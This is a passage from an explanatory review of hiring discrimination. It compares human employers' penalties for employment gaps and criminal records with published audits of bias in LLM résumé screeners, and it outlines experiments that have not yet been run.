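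Weisshaar then asked survey respondents to rate similar résumés. Respondents saw both laid-off applicants and stay-at-home parents as less capable than employed applicants. They also rated stay-at-home parents below laid-off applicants on reliability and on how much they deserved a job, and far below them on commitment. Weisshaar attributes this to an "ideal worker" norm, under which employees are supposed to put work before everything else.

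Seven years later, *Couldn't Care Less?* (D'hert, El Haj and Baert, 2025) found the opposite order. In the study, 260 recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, each rated five invented candidates, using a short table of notes about each one instead of a résumé. Candidates had worked without a break, been unemployed, or left work to care for a child, parent or partner with health problems, to care for foster children, or to be a stay-at-home parent. Breaks lasted less than a year, one to three years, or longer.

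On a 100-point scale, a care break of less than a year lowered the interview rating by 7.9 points compared with continuous employment, and unemployment of the same length lowered it by 17.5. A break of one to three years lowered the rating by a further 5.2 points, and a longer break by a further 9.0. The estimated loss is about 13 points for two years of caring for a parent, as in Dana's case, and about 23 for two years of unemployment.

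The kind of care made no significant difference to the interview or hiring ratings, but it did affect what recruiters assumed about the candidates. They rated people who had looked after their own children as less committed than other carers, and as less available for work than even the unemployed. In *What explains the motherhood penalty in hiring?*, El Haj (2025) reports that Flemish recruiters also expect mothers to be less flexible and more often absent than childless women. Applicants who give childcare as the reason for a gap reveal that they have children, which could add to the penalty.

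The recruiters also scored candidates from 0 to 10 on traits that might explain the penalty. Availability was the largest problem for carers, who scored 1.1 points below employed candidates, about the same gap as for the unemployed. Carers were rated 0.6 points worse than employed candidates on commitment and 0.5 points worse on loss of skills, compared with 1.2 and 1.3 points for the unemployed. Carers scored 0.7 points higher than employed candidates on warmth, but this did not make up for the rest.

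D'hert and colleagues also tested whether one added sentence could reduce the penalty. Describing the candidate as flexible, or as able to adapt well to changing situations, raised the ratings of carers, but noting that the candidate had few responsibilities outside work did not. The helpful sentences raised the ratings of employed candidates about as much, so the difference in ratings between carers and employed candidates did not shrink. None of the sentences helped unemployed candidates.

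The two studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite rankings. Weisshaar recorded what American employers did with applications for professional jobs. The Flemish recruiters knew they were in a study, could recommend as many candidates as they liked, and rated people for jobs ranging from cleaner to ICT analyst. Weisshaar's unemployed applicants had also been laid off, a respectable reason for being out of work, while the stay-at-home parents had chosen to leave. Weisshaar's field experiment is stronger evidence of what employers do, but the only caregivers it covers are stay-at-home parents, so the Flemish study is the better guide to how employers treat gaps spent caring for a sick parent or partner.

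### Résumés without dates

Applicants can also avoid showing the gap by listing the number of years in each job instead of the start and end dates. Kristal, Nicks and colleagues (2023) tested this format in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*. For example, "2015–2019" becomes "4 years", so the reader can't tell whether one job directly followed another.

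In a field experiment with about 9,000 applications to employers in the United Kingdom, résumés that gave experience in years instead of dates got about 15% more callbacks than dated résumés with a gap, and about 8% more than dated résumés without one. Hiding a gap cannot explain the second result, because those applicants had no gap. In follow-up online experiments, the researchers found that the format helped because it made applicants' experience easier to notice.

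Applicants can easily adopt the format without waiting for employers to change. An employer could get a similar result by having its software convert dates into the number of years worked before a recruiter sees them. The experiment does not show how well each kind of applicant tracking system handles the format. A parser that expects a start and an end date may leave those fields blank, and a knockout question about recent work would still rule Dana out.

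### Three explanations for the penalty

One explanation for the penalty is that people lose skills while they are out of work. If skills fade steadily, the penalty should keep growing with time, be the same in good and bad labour markets, and not depend on the reason for the gap. The Flemish ratings fell with longer breaks, which fits the first prediction. The American callbacks do not fit the first two, because they stopped falling after eight months and their decline depended on local unemployment. The Flemish recruiters also assumed that unemployed people had lost far more skill than carers, which does not fit the third.

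A second explanation is that employers read a long gap as a sign that other employers have rejected the applicant. This predicts a larger penalty where jobs are plentiful, because a good applicant should have found one quickly, while in a slump even good applicants wait. Kroft and colleagues found this pattern. They contrast the rejection explanation with a model in which employers pick whoever has been out of work for the shortest time, which predicts a smaller penalty where jobs are plentiful because long-term unemployed applicants face less competition there. The rejection explanation also predicts that a new job removes the penalty for an earlier gap, as Eriksson and Rooth found, and that a carer should do better than someone who searched for two years without success. The Flemish results match this last prediction, but Weisshaar's do not.

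The third explanation is that employers doubt the commitment of applicants with gaps. If so, the reason for a gap should matter more than its length, people who chose to leave should do worse than those who lost their jobs, and reassurance should help. Weisshaar's results fit the first two predictions well. In the Flemish study, reassurance about flexibility helped carers, but no more than it helped people in work. Doubts about commitment also can't easily explain why laid-off applicants got a third fewer callbacks than employed ones.

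The second explanation fits unexplained gaps best, and the third is needed to explain how employers treat parents who left work by choice. Employers may well act on both, and on some belief about skills. A paired test therefore mixes several effects if researchers add a gap to a résumé without deciding whether to state a reason for it.

### Human baselines by kind of gap

The table gives the callback ratio for each kind of gap, calculated from the two callback rates where a study reports them. It leaves out the Flemish study, which measured ratings instead of callbacks.

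| Kind of gap | Compared with | Callback rates | Callback ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, 8 months, no reason given (US, 2011–12) | 1 month out of work | about 4% and 7% | about 0.55 | Kroft and colleagues |
| Current, 9 months, low- and medium-skill jobs (Sweden, 2007) | No such gap | not reported here by group | about 0.80 | Eriksson and Rooth, in Chicago Policy Review |
| Current, 9 months, high-skill jobs (Sweden, 2007) | No such gap | not reported here by group | about 1 | Eriksson and Rooth, in Chicago Policy Review |
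| Past, followed by a job (Sweden, 2007) | No such gap | not reported here by group | about 1 | Eriksson and Rooth, in Chicago Policy Review |
| Current, up to 12 months, women aged 35–58 (US, 2012–14) | Shorter gaps | no difference by length | about 1 | Farber and colleagues, first experiment |
| Current, 52 weeks (US, 2017) | 0 to 24 weeks out of work | 9.1% and about 11.7% | 0.78 | Farber and colleagues, 2017 experiment |
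| Layoff, 18 months, mothers (US, 2015–16) | Employed mothers | 9.7% and 15.3% | 0.63 | Weisshaar |
| Layoff, 18 months, fathers (US, 2015–16) | Employed fathers | 8.8% and 14.6% | 0.60 | Weisshaar |
| Childcare, 18 months, mothers (US, 2015–16) | Employed mothers | 4.9% and 15.3% | 0.32 | Weisshaar |
| Childcare, 18 months, fathers (US, 2015–16) | Employed fathers | 5.4% and 14.6% | 0.37 | Weisshaar |

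## Employment gaps: how LLM screeners respond

Experiments on human employers cover gaps of many lengths, with and without an explanation. Experiments on LLM screeners cover only parental leave and date from 2023. One of the models tested penalized the leave heavily and another hardly at all, but developers have since retired all the models involved. In 2026, other researchers asked ten newer models whether people with employment gaps do their jobs as well as others, and on balance all ten models' answers favored the people with gaps. Nobody appears to have published a paired test of how a model from 2025 or 2026 screens a résumé with a gap.

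### Parental leave in a yes/no test

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and the first version of Anthropic's Claude on 334 real, anonymized résumés from people in information technology (where women hold about 27% of jobs), teaching (73%) and construction (4%). They gave each résumé four names, one for each combination of two races and two genders.

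To signal a gap, they added a sentence saying the applicant took two years of maternity or paternity leave to look after two children. They based the wording on online career advice and changed nothing else, so applicants with and without the sentence have the same jobs and years of experience. The test therefore measures the effect of mentioning leave, not the effect of lost experience or missing dates.

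The prompt asked whether the résumé was appropriate for a job category, such as teacher, and allowed only "Yes" or "No". The researchers knew each résumé's category, so they could calculate the true positive rate, the share of résumés from a category that the model correctly accepted for it. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 teachers' résumés without the leave sentence and 65 of the same 100 with it. The true positive rate falls from 80% to 65%, so adding the sentence makes the model reject 15 more suitable teachers. Veldanda and colleagues flagged differences of more than 15% and checked separately whether each could be due to chance. In their charts, the threshold was 15% of the higher rate, or 12 percentage points in this example.

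Claude accepted significantly fewer women when they mentioned maternity leave. Mentioning leave made no significant difference to the true positive rates of Bard or GPT-3.5 in any of the three fields. Across all the résumés, including those from other fields that a model should reject, it changed the share that Claude accepted by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with at most 3.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 1 point for Bard. None of the three models treated Black and white names, or male and female names, significantly differently.

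Bard's even results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem because the task was easy. A builder's résumé is easy to recognize even if it mentions children, and Bard and GPT-3.5 sorted about 94% of résumés correctly. Claude sorted only 68% correctly, so more of its decisions may have been close enough for one sentence to change them. An employer choosing five people to interview from 100 qualified builders faces many more close decisions than this test included.

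The researchers later ran Claude and Bard on all 24 job categories in the collection. For nine of those categories, the table shows the difference in true positive rate between résumés with and without maternity leave. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Job category | Claude (points) | Bard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Human resources | 0.9 | 5.2* |
| Outsourced business services | 4.6 | 15.9* |
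| Information technology | 5.8* | 0.4 |
| Teacher | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Construction | 15.2* | 5.6 |
| Aviation | 22.7* | 13.1* |
| Agriculture | 31.0* | 6.0 |
| Automobile | 44.4* | 9.7 |

Claude's difference was significant in 19 of the 24 categories and exceeded 15 points in five. Bard's was significant in eight, where chance would produce about one, but exceeded 15 points in only one. So Bard reacted to maternity leave in some fields outside the original three. The published figures give the size of Bard's differences but not their direction, so they don't show whether the leave hurt applicants. Claude's largest difference probably comes from a small sample, since the fractions suggest that the automobile category had only 36 résumés.

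One of Claude's smallest differences was in accounting, the category closest to the accounts clerk job Dana applied for. But Dana was caring for a parent, and no published test of an LLM, including this one, covers that kind of leave.

Moving the leave sentence elsewhere in the résumé reduced its effect on the share of résumés Claude accepted from 18–24 percentage points to 10–12. Adding a statement to the prompt that the employer offers equal opportunities reduced the effect to 9 points in information technology, left it at about 25 in teaching and raised it to 32 in construction. The same statement reduced Claude's penalty for women who disclosed a pregnancy from 31–39 points to 3–14. Claude may have associated equal opportunity more readily with pregnancy, which American law protects explicitly, than with time spent at home.

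Claude 2, the next version, still had significant differences of 17 points in information technology and 13 in teaching. The smaller of two Llama 2 models from Meta had differences of up to 6 points, and the larger had none above 2.

The NYU Tandon School of Engineering press release *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023) overstated one of the study's findings by describing ChatGPT's results on parental gaps as consistently biased. In the paper, GPT-3.5 showed bias on leave only in how often it correctly rejected résumés from other fields. Its acceptance of suitable applicants did not change significantly.

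The closest human baseline is Weisshaar's field experiment, in which stay-at-home mothers got about a third as many callbacks as employed mothers. Claude's results point in the same direction, but the sizes of the effects are not comparable. Weisshaar measured invitations to interview, while Veldanda and colleagues asked only whether a résumé fitted a field, with no competing applicants. All of Weisshaar's applicants were parents, but in the LLM test only the applicants with leave mentioned children, so the penalty there may partly be for having children.

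### Why summaries reduced the penalty

Recruiters may prefer a summary to a full résumé, and classifying a summary for several jobs costs less than classifying the full résumé each time. Veldanda and colleagues therefore had each model summarize the résumés, keeping the most important information for employment, and then asked the same yes/no question about the summaries. The differences on parental leave were no longer significant for any of the three models.

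One possible reason is that the summaries often omitted the leave, and the model can't penalize leave that isn't mentioned. GPT-3.5 mentioned the leave in 22% to 65% of summaries, depending on the field and the applicant's name. Claude mentioned it in about 30% of summaries for women in information technology and half of those for women teachers. The researchers' higher figure, that summaries kept sensitive details in up to 94% of cases, refers to pregnancy.

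Omission doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers again found little sign of bias when they looked only at summaries that still mentioned the sensitive detail. They hypothesize that a summary makes it easier for the model to attend to what matters for the job. In a full résumé, a personal statement about nursery school stands out from the work history. A summary may reduce it to a few neutral words among the applicant's skills.

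This check was not very sensitive. Only about 70 of Claude's 240 summaries of women's résumés in information technology mentioned the leave, so a difference of a few points would be hard to detect. The researchers also could not test their hypothesis directly, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not give outsiders access to the models' inner workings.

The researchers also tested Alpaca, a small open model that could not process a full résumé, so they had GPT-3.5 summarize the original résumés and then added the leave sentence to the summaries. Alpaca's answers differed significantly between summaries with and without that sentence. A short summary therefore does not protect applicants from every model, at least when it includes the leave sentence in its original wording.

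Veldanda and colleagues tried to find out why Alpaca rejected people by giving it two prompts that differed only in the sentence about leave. Both prompts told it that the résumé was unsuitable and ended with "because". Contrastive input decoding then built the answer by repeatedly choosing the next word whose probability differed most between the two prompts. Some answers described information about maternity leave as irrelevant to the job and something that could count as a liability. Since the prompts had already declared the applicant unsuitable, the technique shows what Alpaca associated with leave but not how often those associations led to a rejection.

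An employer can't assume that adding a summary step will remove a gap penalty, because the result came from one summarizing prompt and models no longer in use.

### ChatGPT's ratings of parents

In a University of Melbourne study, *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, Frermann, Njoto and colleagues (2023) wrote strong CVs for six occupations, varied the name to suggest a man or a woman, and added a parental leave gap to half of the CVs. They then asked ChatGPT to rate how qualified each applicant was from 0 to 100, instead of answering yes or no, 30 times per CV.

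ChatGPT gave men and women equivalent scores, but it scored applicants with parental leave lower in all six occupations, whether they were mothers or fathers. The study ran each CV 30 times, so the differences are unlikely to come from random variation in ChatGPT's answers. The article does not give the size of the differences, the length of the leave or the version of ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell how many interviews applicants might lose because of the lower scores.

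The group does not appear to have published the ChatGPT test as a full paper. Their later journal article, *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi-Automated Hiring Systems* (Njoto, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), covers a different experiment. They sent CVs to 211 American job advertisements in three occupations and counted the responses. Fathers with an extended leave fared worst, followed by mothers with one, and applicants without leave did better. The experiment was small, and the employers may have used software, recruiters or both, so it cannot show how an LLM would have treated the same CVs.

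The ChatGPT result is in the same direction as Weisshaar's, where stay-at-home mothers and fathers both received fewer callbacks. The Flemish recruiters studied by D'hert and colleagues would be a better comparison because they also rated candidates on a 100-point scale. But without ChatGPT's scores, we can't tell whether it was harsher or more lenient than those recruiters.

In both 2023 tests, models that treated men's and women's names alike still marked down parental leave. Frermann and colleagues point out that this penalty falls mainly on women, who do most of the caring and are more likely to have these gaps. An audit by gender can miss the penalty. Suppose a screener advances 60% of applicants without leave and 45% of those with it, regardless of gender, and that 30% of the women and 5% of the men have leave on their résumés. It advances 55.5% of women and 59.3% of men, an impact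 ratio of 0.94, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The callback ratio for applicants with leave, compared with those without, is only 0.75.

### Ten newer models and their opinions on gaps

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models about employment gaps without showing them any résumés. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and the questions were in 12 languages. One statement was that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and the other was the opposite. Each came with a short justification, and the model had to choose between strongly agree, agree, disagree and strongly disagree.

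Asking about both statements guards against models that tend to agree with whatever they read. The researchers put each statement to each model 30 times per language, varying the instructions around it, which gave 720 answers per model. A second LLM sorted the answers into categories, since models often hedge or explain instead of picking an option. Strong agreement counted as +2, agreement as +1, a neutral answer as 0, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2. The final score is

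score = (A − R) / 2

where A is the average answer to the favourable statement and R the average answer to its opposite. A model that agreed equally with both would score 0.

| Model | Gap candidates perform as well (A) | They do not (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.71 | −1.85 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.35 | −1.73 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | −1.12 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.85 | −1.03 | 0.94 |
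| Kimi K2 | 0.61 | −1.05 | 0.83 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 0.47 | −0.88 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.21 | −1.27 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | −0.01 | −0.78 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.10 | −0.78 | 0.34 |

All ten scores are positive, and the direction was the same in every language. But only seven models agreed on average that people with gaps perform as well as others. Qwen3-235B leaned slightly against that statement, and its score is positive because it rejected the opposite statement more firmly. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 Flash were close to neutral on the favourable statement, and GLM gave neutral answers 30% of the time overall. These three models seem to have avoided generalizing about people with gaps in either direction, which is a weaker position than agreeing that they perform as well.

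Guey and colleagues call the result a preference rather than a bias because they know of no published study that establishes whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. The preference may be justified, but the models' outputs are more confident than the evidence allows.

The Flemish recruiters and the executives surveyed by Fuller and colleagues held less favourable views of people with gaps. It is reasonable to compare these opinions with the models' answers, though nobody put the same statements to recruiters. The comparison doesn't show whether callback rates differ.

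### Why an opinion does not predict a score

Guey and colleagues note that their method measures how a model responds to a claim, not how it behaves in a hiring process. The two can differ partly because the statements concern performance on the job, whereas a screener compares a written application with a job description. A model may agree that Dana would do the job as well as anyone and still give Dana 3 out of 5 for experience instead of 4, because the posting asks for recent experience with a particular accounting program. If the employer interviews only applicants who score at least 4, Dana won't get an interview.

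A model's agreement with a general statement also doesn't show how it breaks ties. GPT-5.2 could give a gap almost no weight and still always rank Dana below an otherwise identical candidate with no gap.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model could judge people with gaps unfavorably when responding to the statements, which mention the gap explicitly, but overlook the gap in Dana's résumé, where only the dates show it.

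What human employers say about discrimination is a poor guide to what they do, and there is some evidence of a similar mismatch in LLMs. Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bai and colleagues titled *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. It is unknown whether this holds for employment gaps, because nobody has tested the same model on both the statements and a set of paired résumés.

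An LLM's opinions about employment gaps matter when employers ask for them. A recruiter deciding whether to set a six-month limit on gaps could ask GPT-5.2, which would probably advise against it. That advice could help Dana more than a fair score would, because a knockout rule rejects an application before any LLM reads it.

### The missing tests of current models

Recent audits of LLM screeners have left out employment gaps. Gao and colleagues gave the two candidates in each pair identical employment histories. Yashwant and colleagues varied signs of sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 177 occupations, with 100 candidate profiles for each and eight demographic versions of every profile. The researchers calculated each candidate's job dates backwards from a fixed application date,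 so the résumés seem to show continuous work.

The likely reason is that auditors choose signals from lists of legally protected characteristics, which rarely include employment history. Cost can't be the obstacle, because 200 pairs of résumés, or 400 calls to a model, could be enough to detect a penalty for gaps. Suppose a model advances 50% of applicants with continuous work histories and 39% of those with a year's gap, which matches the callback ratio of 0.78 that Farber and colleagues found among American employers in 2017. In 200 pairs, the model might advance only the continuous résumé 30 times and only the one with the gap 8 times. McNemar's test then gives (22 − 1)² / 38 = 11.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

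Designing the résumés is harder, because inserting a gap either shortens the applicant's total experience or makes the applicant older. A good test therefore needs two résumés for comparison, one with the same experience and one with the same age. It also needs separate versions for an unexplained gap, a layoff and a period of care, because human employers treat these differently. The tester should also ask the model, in a separate run, how long the applicant has been out of work, to check that it detected the gap.

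No LLM result can yet be compared with the human baselines for unemployment, which range from no penalty to losing almost half of all callbacks. For real job seekers in Sweden, Cederlöf and Roman estimate that a year out of work lowers the callback rate by 7.7% for people born there and by 9% for immigrants. An LLM that ignored unexplained gaps would be more lenient than most of these employers, while one that copied the harshest employers would reject many people whom others would interview. The 2023 results can't show which is closer to how LLMs behave, because they cover only parental leave and bias can change between model generations.

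## Criminal records: human employers and LLM screeners

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an LLM judges applications that differ only in a criminal conviction. The evidence on human employers is much stronger. In field experiments in Milwaukee and New York, a felony drug conviction cut callbacks by 29% to 64%, depending on the city and the applicant's race. Other studies cover minor arrests, college graduates and the conditions under which employers would hire someone with a record.

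### A drug conviction in Milwaukee and New York

Employers filling entry-level jobs in 2001 usually expected people to apply in person. Pager (2003), in *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, therefore sent young men to apply for 350 such jobs in and around Milwaukee instead of mailing résumés. The four applicants, known as testers, were 23-year-old college students who posed as high school graduates with steady work histories. The two White testers applied to one set of employers and the two Black testers to another.

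In each pair, one man reported a conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute and 18 months in prison. The two swapped roles every week, so differences in their manner should cancel out. Prison also reduces people's work experience, so Pager gave both men the same amount of experience to measure the stigma of the record alone. The tester with the conviction reported a year without work followed by six months in a prison job. The other tester reported leaving school a year later and then doing six months of similar work for a temporary agency.

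White testers got a callback or an immediate job offer from 34% of employers when they had no record and from 17% when they had a felony conviction. For Black testers, the rates were 14% and 5%. White testers with a conviction therefore did at least as well as Black testers without one, though the difference between 17% and 14% could be due to chance.

In *Sequencing Disadvantage* (2009), Pager, Western and Sugie repeated the experiment with 250 entry-level jobs in New York City in 2004. The table shows the results for both cities.

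| Experiment | Testers | No record | Felony drug conviction | Callback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, 2001 | White | 34% | 17% | 0.50 |
| Milwaukee, 2001 | Black | 14% | 5% | 0.36 |
| New York, 2004 | White | 31% | 22% | 0.71 |
| New York, 2004 | Black | 25% | 10% | 0.40 |

In Milwaukee, whether a record hurt Black testers more than White testers depends on the measure. A conviction lowered the callback rate by 17 percentage points for White testers and only 9 for Black testers, because Black testers received fewer callbacks even without a record. Black testers lost a larger share of their callbacks, but that difference could be due to chance. In New York, Black testers lost more on both measures, and the difference was statistically significant.

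Another New York experiment used a conviction to gauge the size of racial discrimination. Pager, Western and Bonikowski (2009), in *Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market*, sent teams of three men, one White, one Latino and one Black, to 340 employers. At 171 of them, all three had clean records, and the White tester got a positive response 31.0% of the time, the Latino tester 25.2% and the Black tester 15.2%. At the other 169, the White tester reported the same drug conviction as in Milwaukee, and the other two still had clean records. His rate was 17.2%, compared with 15.4% for the Latino tester and 13.0% for the Black tester, and these differences could be due to chance.

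One possible reason is statistical discrimination, with employers guessing that a young Black man may have a record. On three occasions in Milwaukee, employers asked Black testers about their criminal history before they had handed in an application. Employers never asked White testers about this in advance. Pager points out that such suspicion would also make the measured penalty for Black testers too small, because it would already have reduced callbacks for those with clean records.

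These experiments cover one offence, and the testers said they had only recently left prison. The Milwaukee sample left out jobs that the law closes to many people with felony convictions, such as working with children or as an armed guard. Wisconsin law allowed employers to consider a conviction only if it was closely related to the job. *The mark of a criminal record*, Pager's shorter account of the study, gives the example of a convicted embezzler applying for a book-keeping position. The penalty for a criminal record could be larger in places without such a law.

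### Minor arrests and college degrees

Uggen, Vuolo and colleagues (2014), in *The Edge of Stigma*, tested a much weaker signal, a single arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. They sent matched pairs of young Black and White men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs in Minnesota in 2007 and 2008, and one man in each pair reported the arrest. The men who reported it had a callback rate about four percentage points lower than their partners'. According to a summary by the Reentry Resource Center (2015), which helps people returning from prison in New York, the drop was about the same for Black and White men.

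The researchers then interviewed some of the employers. Managers said they had more freedom to overlook an arrest than a felony conviction. They considered how serious and how recent the offence was, and many firmly believed that people are innocent until proven guilty. A résumé screener that treated any mention of police contact as a warning sign would make none of these distinctions.

An experiment in California found no sign that a college degree offsets a criminal record. For *Criminal Record Stigma in the Labor Market for College Graduates*, Cerda-Jara and Harding (2024) sent 1,798 applications from fictitious male graduates to employers in the state's six largest metropolitan areas. The applicants had no record, a record from before their degree, or a record from after it. White men with records got far fewer callbacks than White men without, whether the record came before or after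 the degree. For Black and Latino men, a record made no detectable difference. The researchers think this is because these men got few callbacks even without a record.

The human evidence on race and records is mixed. The penalty for a record was larger for Black men in New York, about equal in Minnesota and undetectable for Black graduates in California. An LLM that penalized Black and White applicants equally for a record would match some of these employers and not others.

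### What makes employers more willing

In New York, testers who spoke to the employer were four to six times as likely to get a callback or an offer as those who did not. Pager, Western and Sugie estimate that personal contact reduced the effect of a record by roughly 15%. Part of the advantage of contact probably arises because employers choose to talk to applicants who already interest them. But the testers' notes describe conversations that seemed to help. The manager of a furniture rental shop asked a White tester whether he had been selling or using drugs. After hearing that the tester was clean and keen to work, the manager said he was inclined to hire him.

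Other conversations ended badly. One employer noticed the word "parole" on an application, learned that the tester had committed a crime, and said he wasn't really hiring. Another said the legal risk was too great. Black testers were about a third less likely than White testers to speak to an employer, so they had fewer chances to explain themselves. If an LLM screens applications before anyone meets the applicants, those it rejects never get this chance.

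An official certificate can also help applicants with records. Cerda-Jara and Harding describe an experiment by Leasure and Anderson that tested one issued in Ohio. Applicants with a record and the certificate received an interview invitation or job offer 25% of the time, compared with 10% for those with a record alone. An LLM could read about such a certificate only if the applicant mentions it and the software passes that information on.

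Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2023), in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, asked hiring managers on a nationwide American staffing platform hypothetical questions about when they would accept workers with records. The answers affected whether such workers could later take jobs at the manager's business. Initially, 39% of businesses were willing to accept workers with a record. More than half were willing if the platform offered insurance against crime and safety problems, one review of the worker's past performance, or a background check covering only the past year. Wage subsidies could achieve similar increases, but at a much higher cost.

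Businesses' willingness to accept workers with records also depended on the job and how hard it was to fill. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that 45% of businesses would accept these workers for jobs without customer contact, 51% for jobs without high-value goods, and 68% when they had trouble filling a job. A survey question that ignored these conditions would miss the differences, as would a test of an LLM that used only one kind of posting.

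The 39% is probably too high for American businesses in general. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized experiments, 45% of the businesses in the study had a company-wide policy on criminal records, compared with 66% nationally. Half of them were open to hiring people with convictions to give them a second chance, compared with 38% nationally.

After the experiment, the platform relaxed its background check requirement and offered the insurance to interested businesses. An employer using an LLM screener could similarly tell it to disregard convictions older than a set number of years. Without such an instruction, how much an old conviction counts depends on the model.

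### How a record could reach an LLM

The application form is the most direct way for a screener to learn about a conviction. In Milwaukee, about three quarters of employers asked about convictions on the form, usually with space to explain. Ban-the-box laws have since removed the question from many forms. Where it remains, a knockout rule may reject everyone who answers yes before the application reaches an LLM. If the LLM does receive the form, it can process the explanation too, such as "one conviction at 19, no offences since". It is unknown whether the explanation would affect the LLM's assessment.

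A résumé can also reveal a criminal record even if the employer doesn't ask about one. Pager's testers listed a job in a state prison and gave a parole officer as a reference. Employment counsellors and parole officers had told Pager that some people with records do this to fill gaps in their work history or to have someone vouch for them. A training course taken in prison would be a similar clue. Pager, Western and Bonikowski reported that this information seemed to have little effect on the decisions of employers who had not asked about records. An LLM processes the whole résumé, so it may detect a line that a busy manager would skip. But if another model summarizes the résumé first, the summary may leave that line out, as often happened with parental leave.

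Screening software may read interview answers as well as the form and the résumé. Gaebler and colleagues gave their LLM a transcript of each applicant's recorded answers, so an applicant who mentioned a conviction in the recording would have disclosed it to the model, perhaps without realizing that software would read the answer.

Background reports usually arrive after screening because checks cost money and employers tend to run them only when they are otherwise ready to hire (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2025). A report could still reach an LLM if the employer used one to summarize it or to recommend whether to go ahead. These reports include arrests as well as convictions, and Cerda-Jara and Harding note that the underlying databases often contain uncorrected errors. An LLM that saw only the report could not tell that an entry was out of date. Many of the graduates Cerda-Jara and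 Harding interviewed had lost provisional job offers after a check.

A web search could reveal the same information much earlier. Uggen and colleagues cite a survey that found 28 states allowing direct internet access to criminal records, and some companies publish mugshots. An LLM with a search tool could find these pages while researching an applicant. It could also find the record of someone else with the same name, and the applicant could not correct the mistake because the employer would not have asked about a record.

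Finally, a model might infer a criminal record from an employment gap, even if the applicant discloses none. An 18-month prison sentence can look the same on a résumé as 18 months of unemployment or caring for a relative. Dana has never been to prison, but a reader who sees two empty years could suspect it. Cues to race could strengthen the suspicion, as they seem to have done for the employers who questioned the Black testers in Milwaukee. Removing names may not remove these cues. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumés with identifying details removed, cites research in which ethnicity could still be inferred from subtle cultural details.

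### Indirect evidence from dialect

Convictions, like employment gaps, may be missing from audits of LLM screeners because auditors tend to choose protected characteristics. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), for example, studies disability. In 2003, Pager made a similar point about audits of human employers. Researchers then mostly studied race, gender and age, and few people saw hiring people with records as a civil rights issue.

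The closest evidence concerns dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on texts in African American English and Standardized American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart used "I am". The researchers asked each model about the person who had said each text, then compared how strongly it predicted words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" for the two versions. In one set of tests, the two texts had the same meaning and nothing mentioned race, so any difference in the predictions had to come from the dialect.

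The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives than Americans had used to describe Black people in any of the surveys used for comparison, the earliest from 1933. GPT-4's five strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

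Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. When sentencing defendants for first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty more often if the defendant's statement was in African American English. Using larger models did not solve the problem. Training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, could widen the difference between the models' open statements and their decisions.

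This is strong evidence that the tested models linked a sign of race with crime, but it doesn't show how a model would treat a known conviction. To test that, researchers would need to vary the conviction, rather than the dialect, and observe whether the applicant advances, rather than the verdict. A model could readily associate African American English with crime and still advance a good applicant with an old drug conviction, or the reverse.

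The task also differs from résumé screening. The models matched speakers to occupations from a few informal sentences, whereas a screener compares an application with a job description and has qualifications to consider. Résumés also consist mostly of short formal phrases that leave little room for dialect. Transcripts of recorded interviews leave more, so the results are more concerning for systems that use them. The newest model tested was GPT-4, and later models could behave differently.

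The study is more useful as further evidence that a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to its decisions. GPT-4's praise for African Americans did not predict its judgments of people who wrote in African American English. Similarly, a favourable answer about people with convictions might not predict the scores the model would give them.

### The missing experiment

A test of LLM screeners could easily recreate Pager's four conditions. For each job posting, the tester would write one application in four versions, with a typically White or Black name and with or without a conviction. Gao and colleagues have already shown how to do most of this by varying only the names, using four pairs of candidates for each posting. The new test would also vary the answer to a question about convictions.

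A name signals race less strongly than meeting the applicant in person, so Pager doubted that a written test could handle race well. Testers should therefore check that the model has identified the applicant's race, as Gaebler and colleagues did. They should also check that it has identified the conviction, the offence and its date.

Pager's testers signalled their criminal record in several ways at once, through the form answer, the prison job and the parole officer. A test of a model can separate these signals by using different versions of the application. In one, the applicant answers yes on the form and the résumé stays the same. In another, the form has no question and the résumé lists a prison job. A third leaves the months in prison blank. If the prison-job version does worse than the blank one, applicants would be better off leaving the time unexplained, at least with that model.

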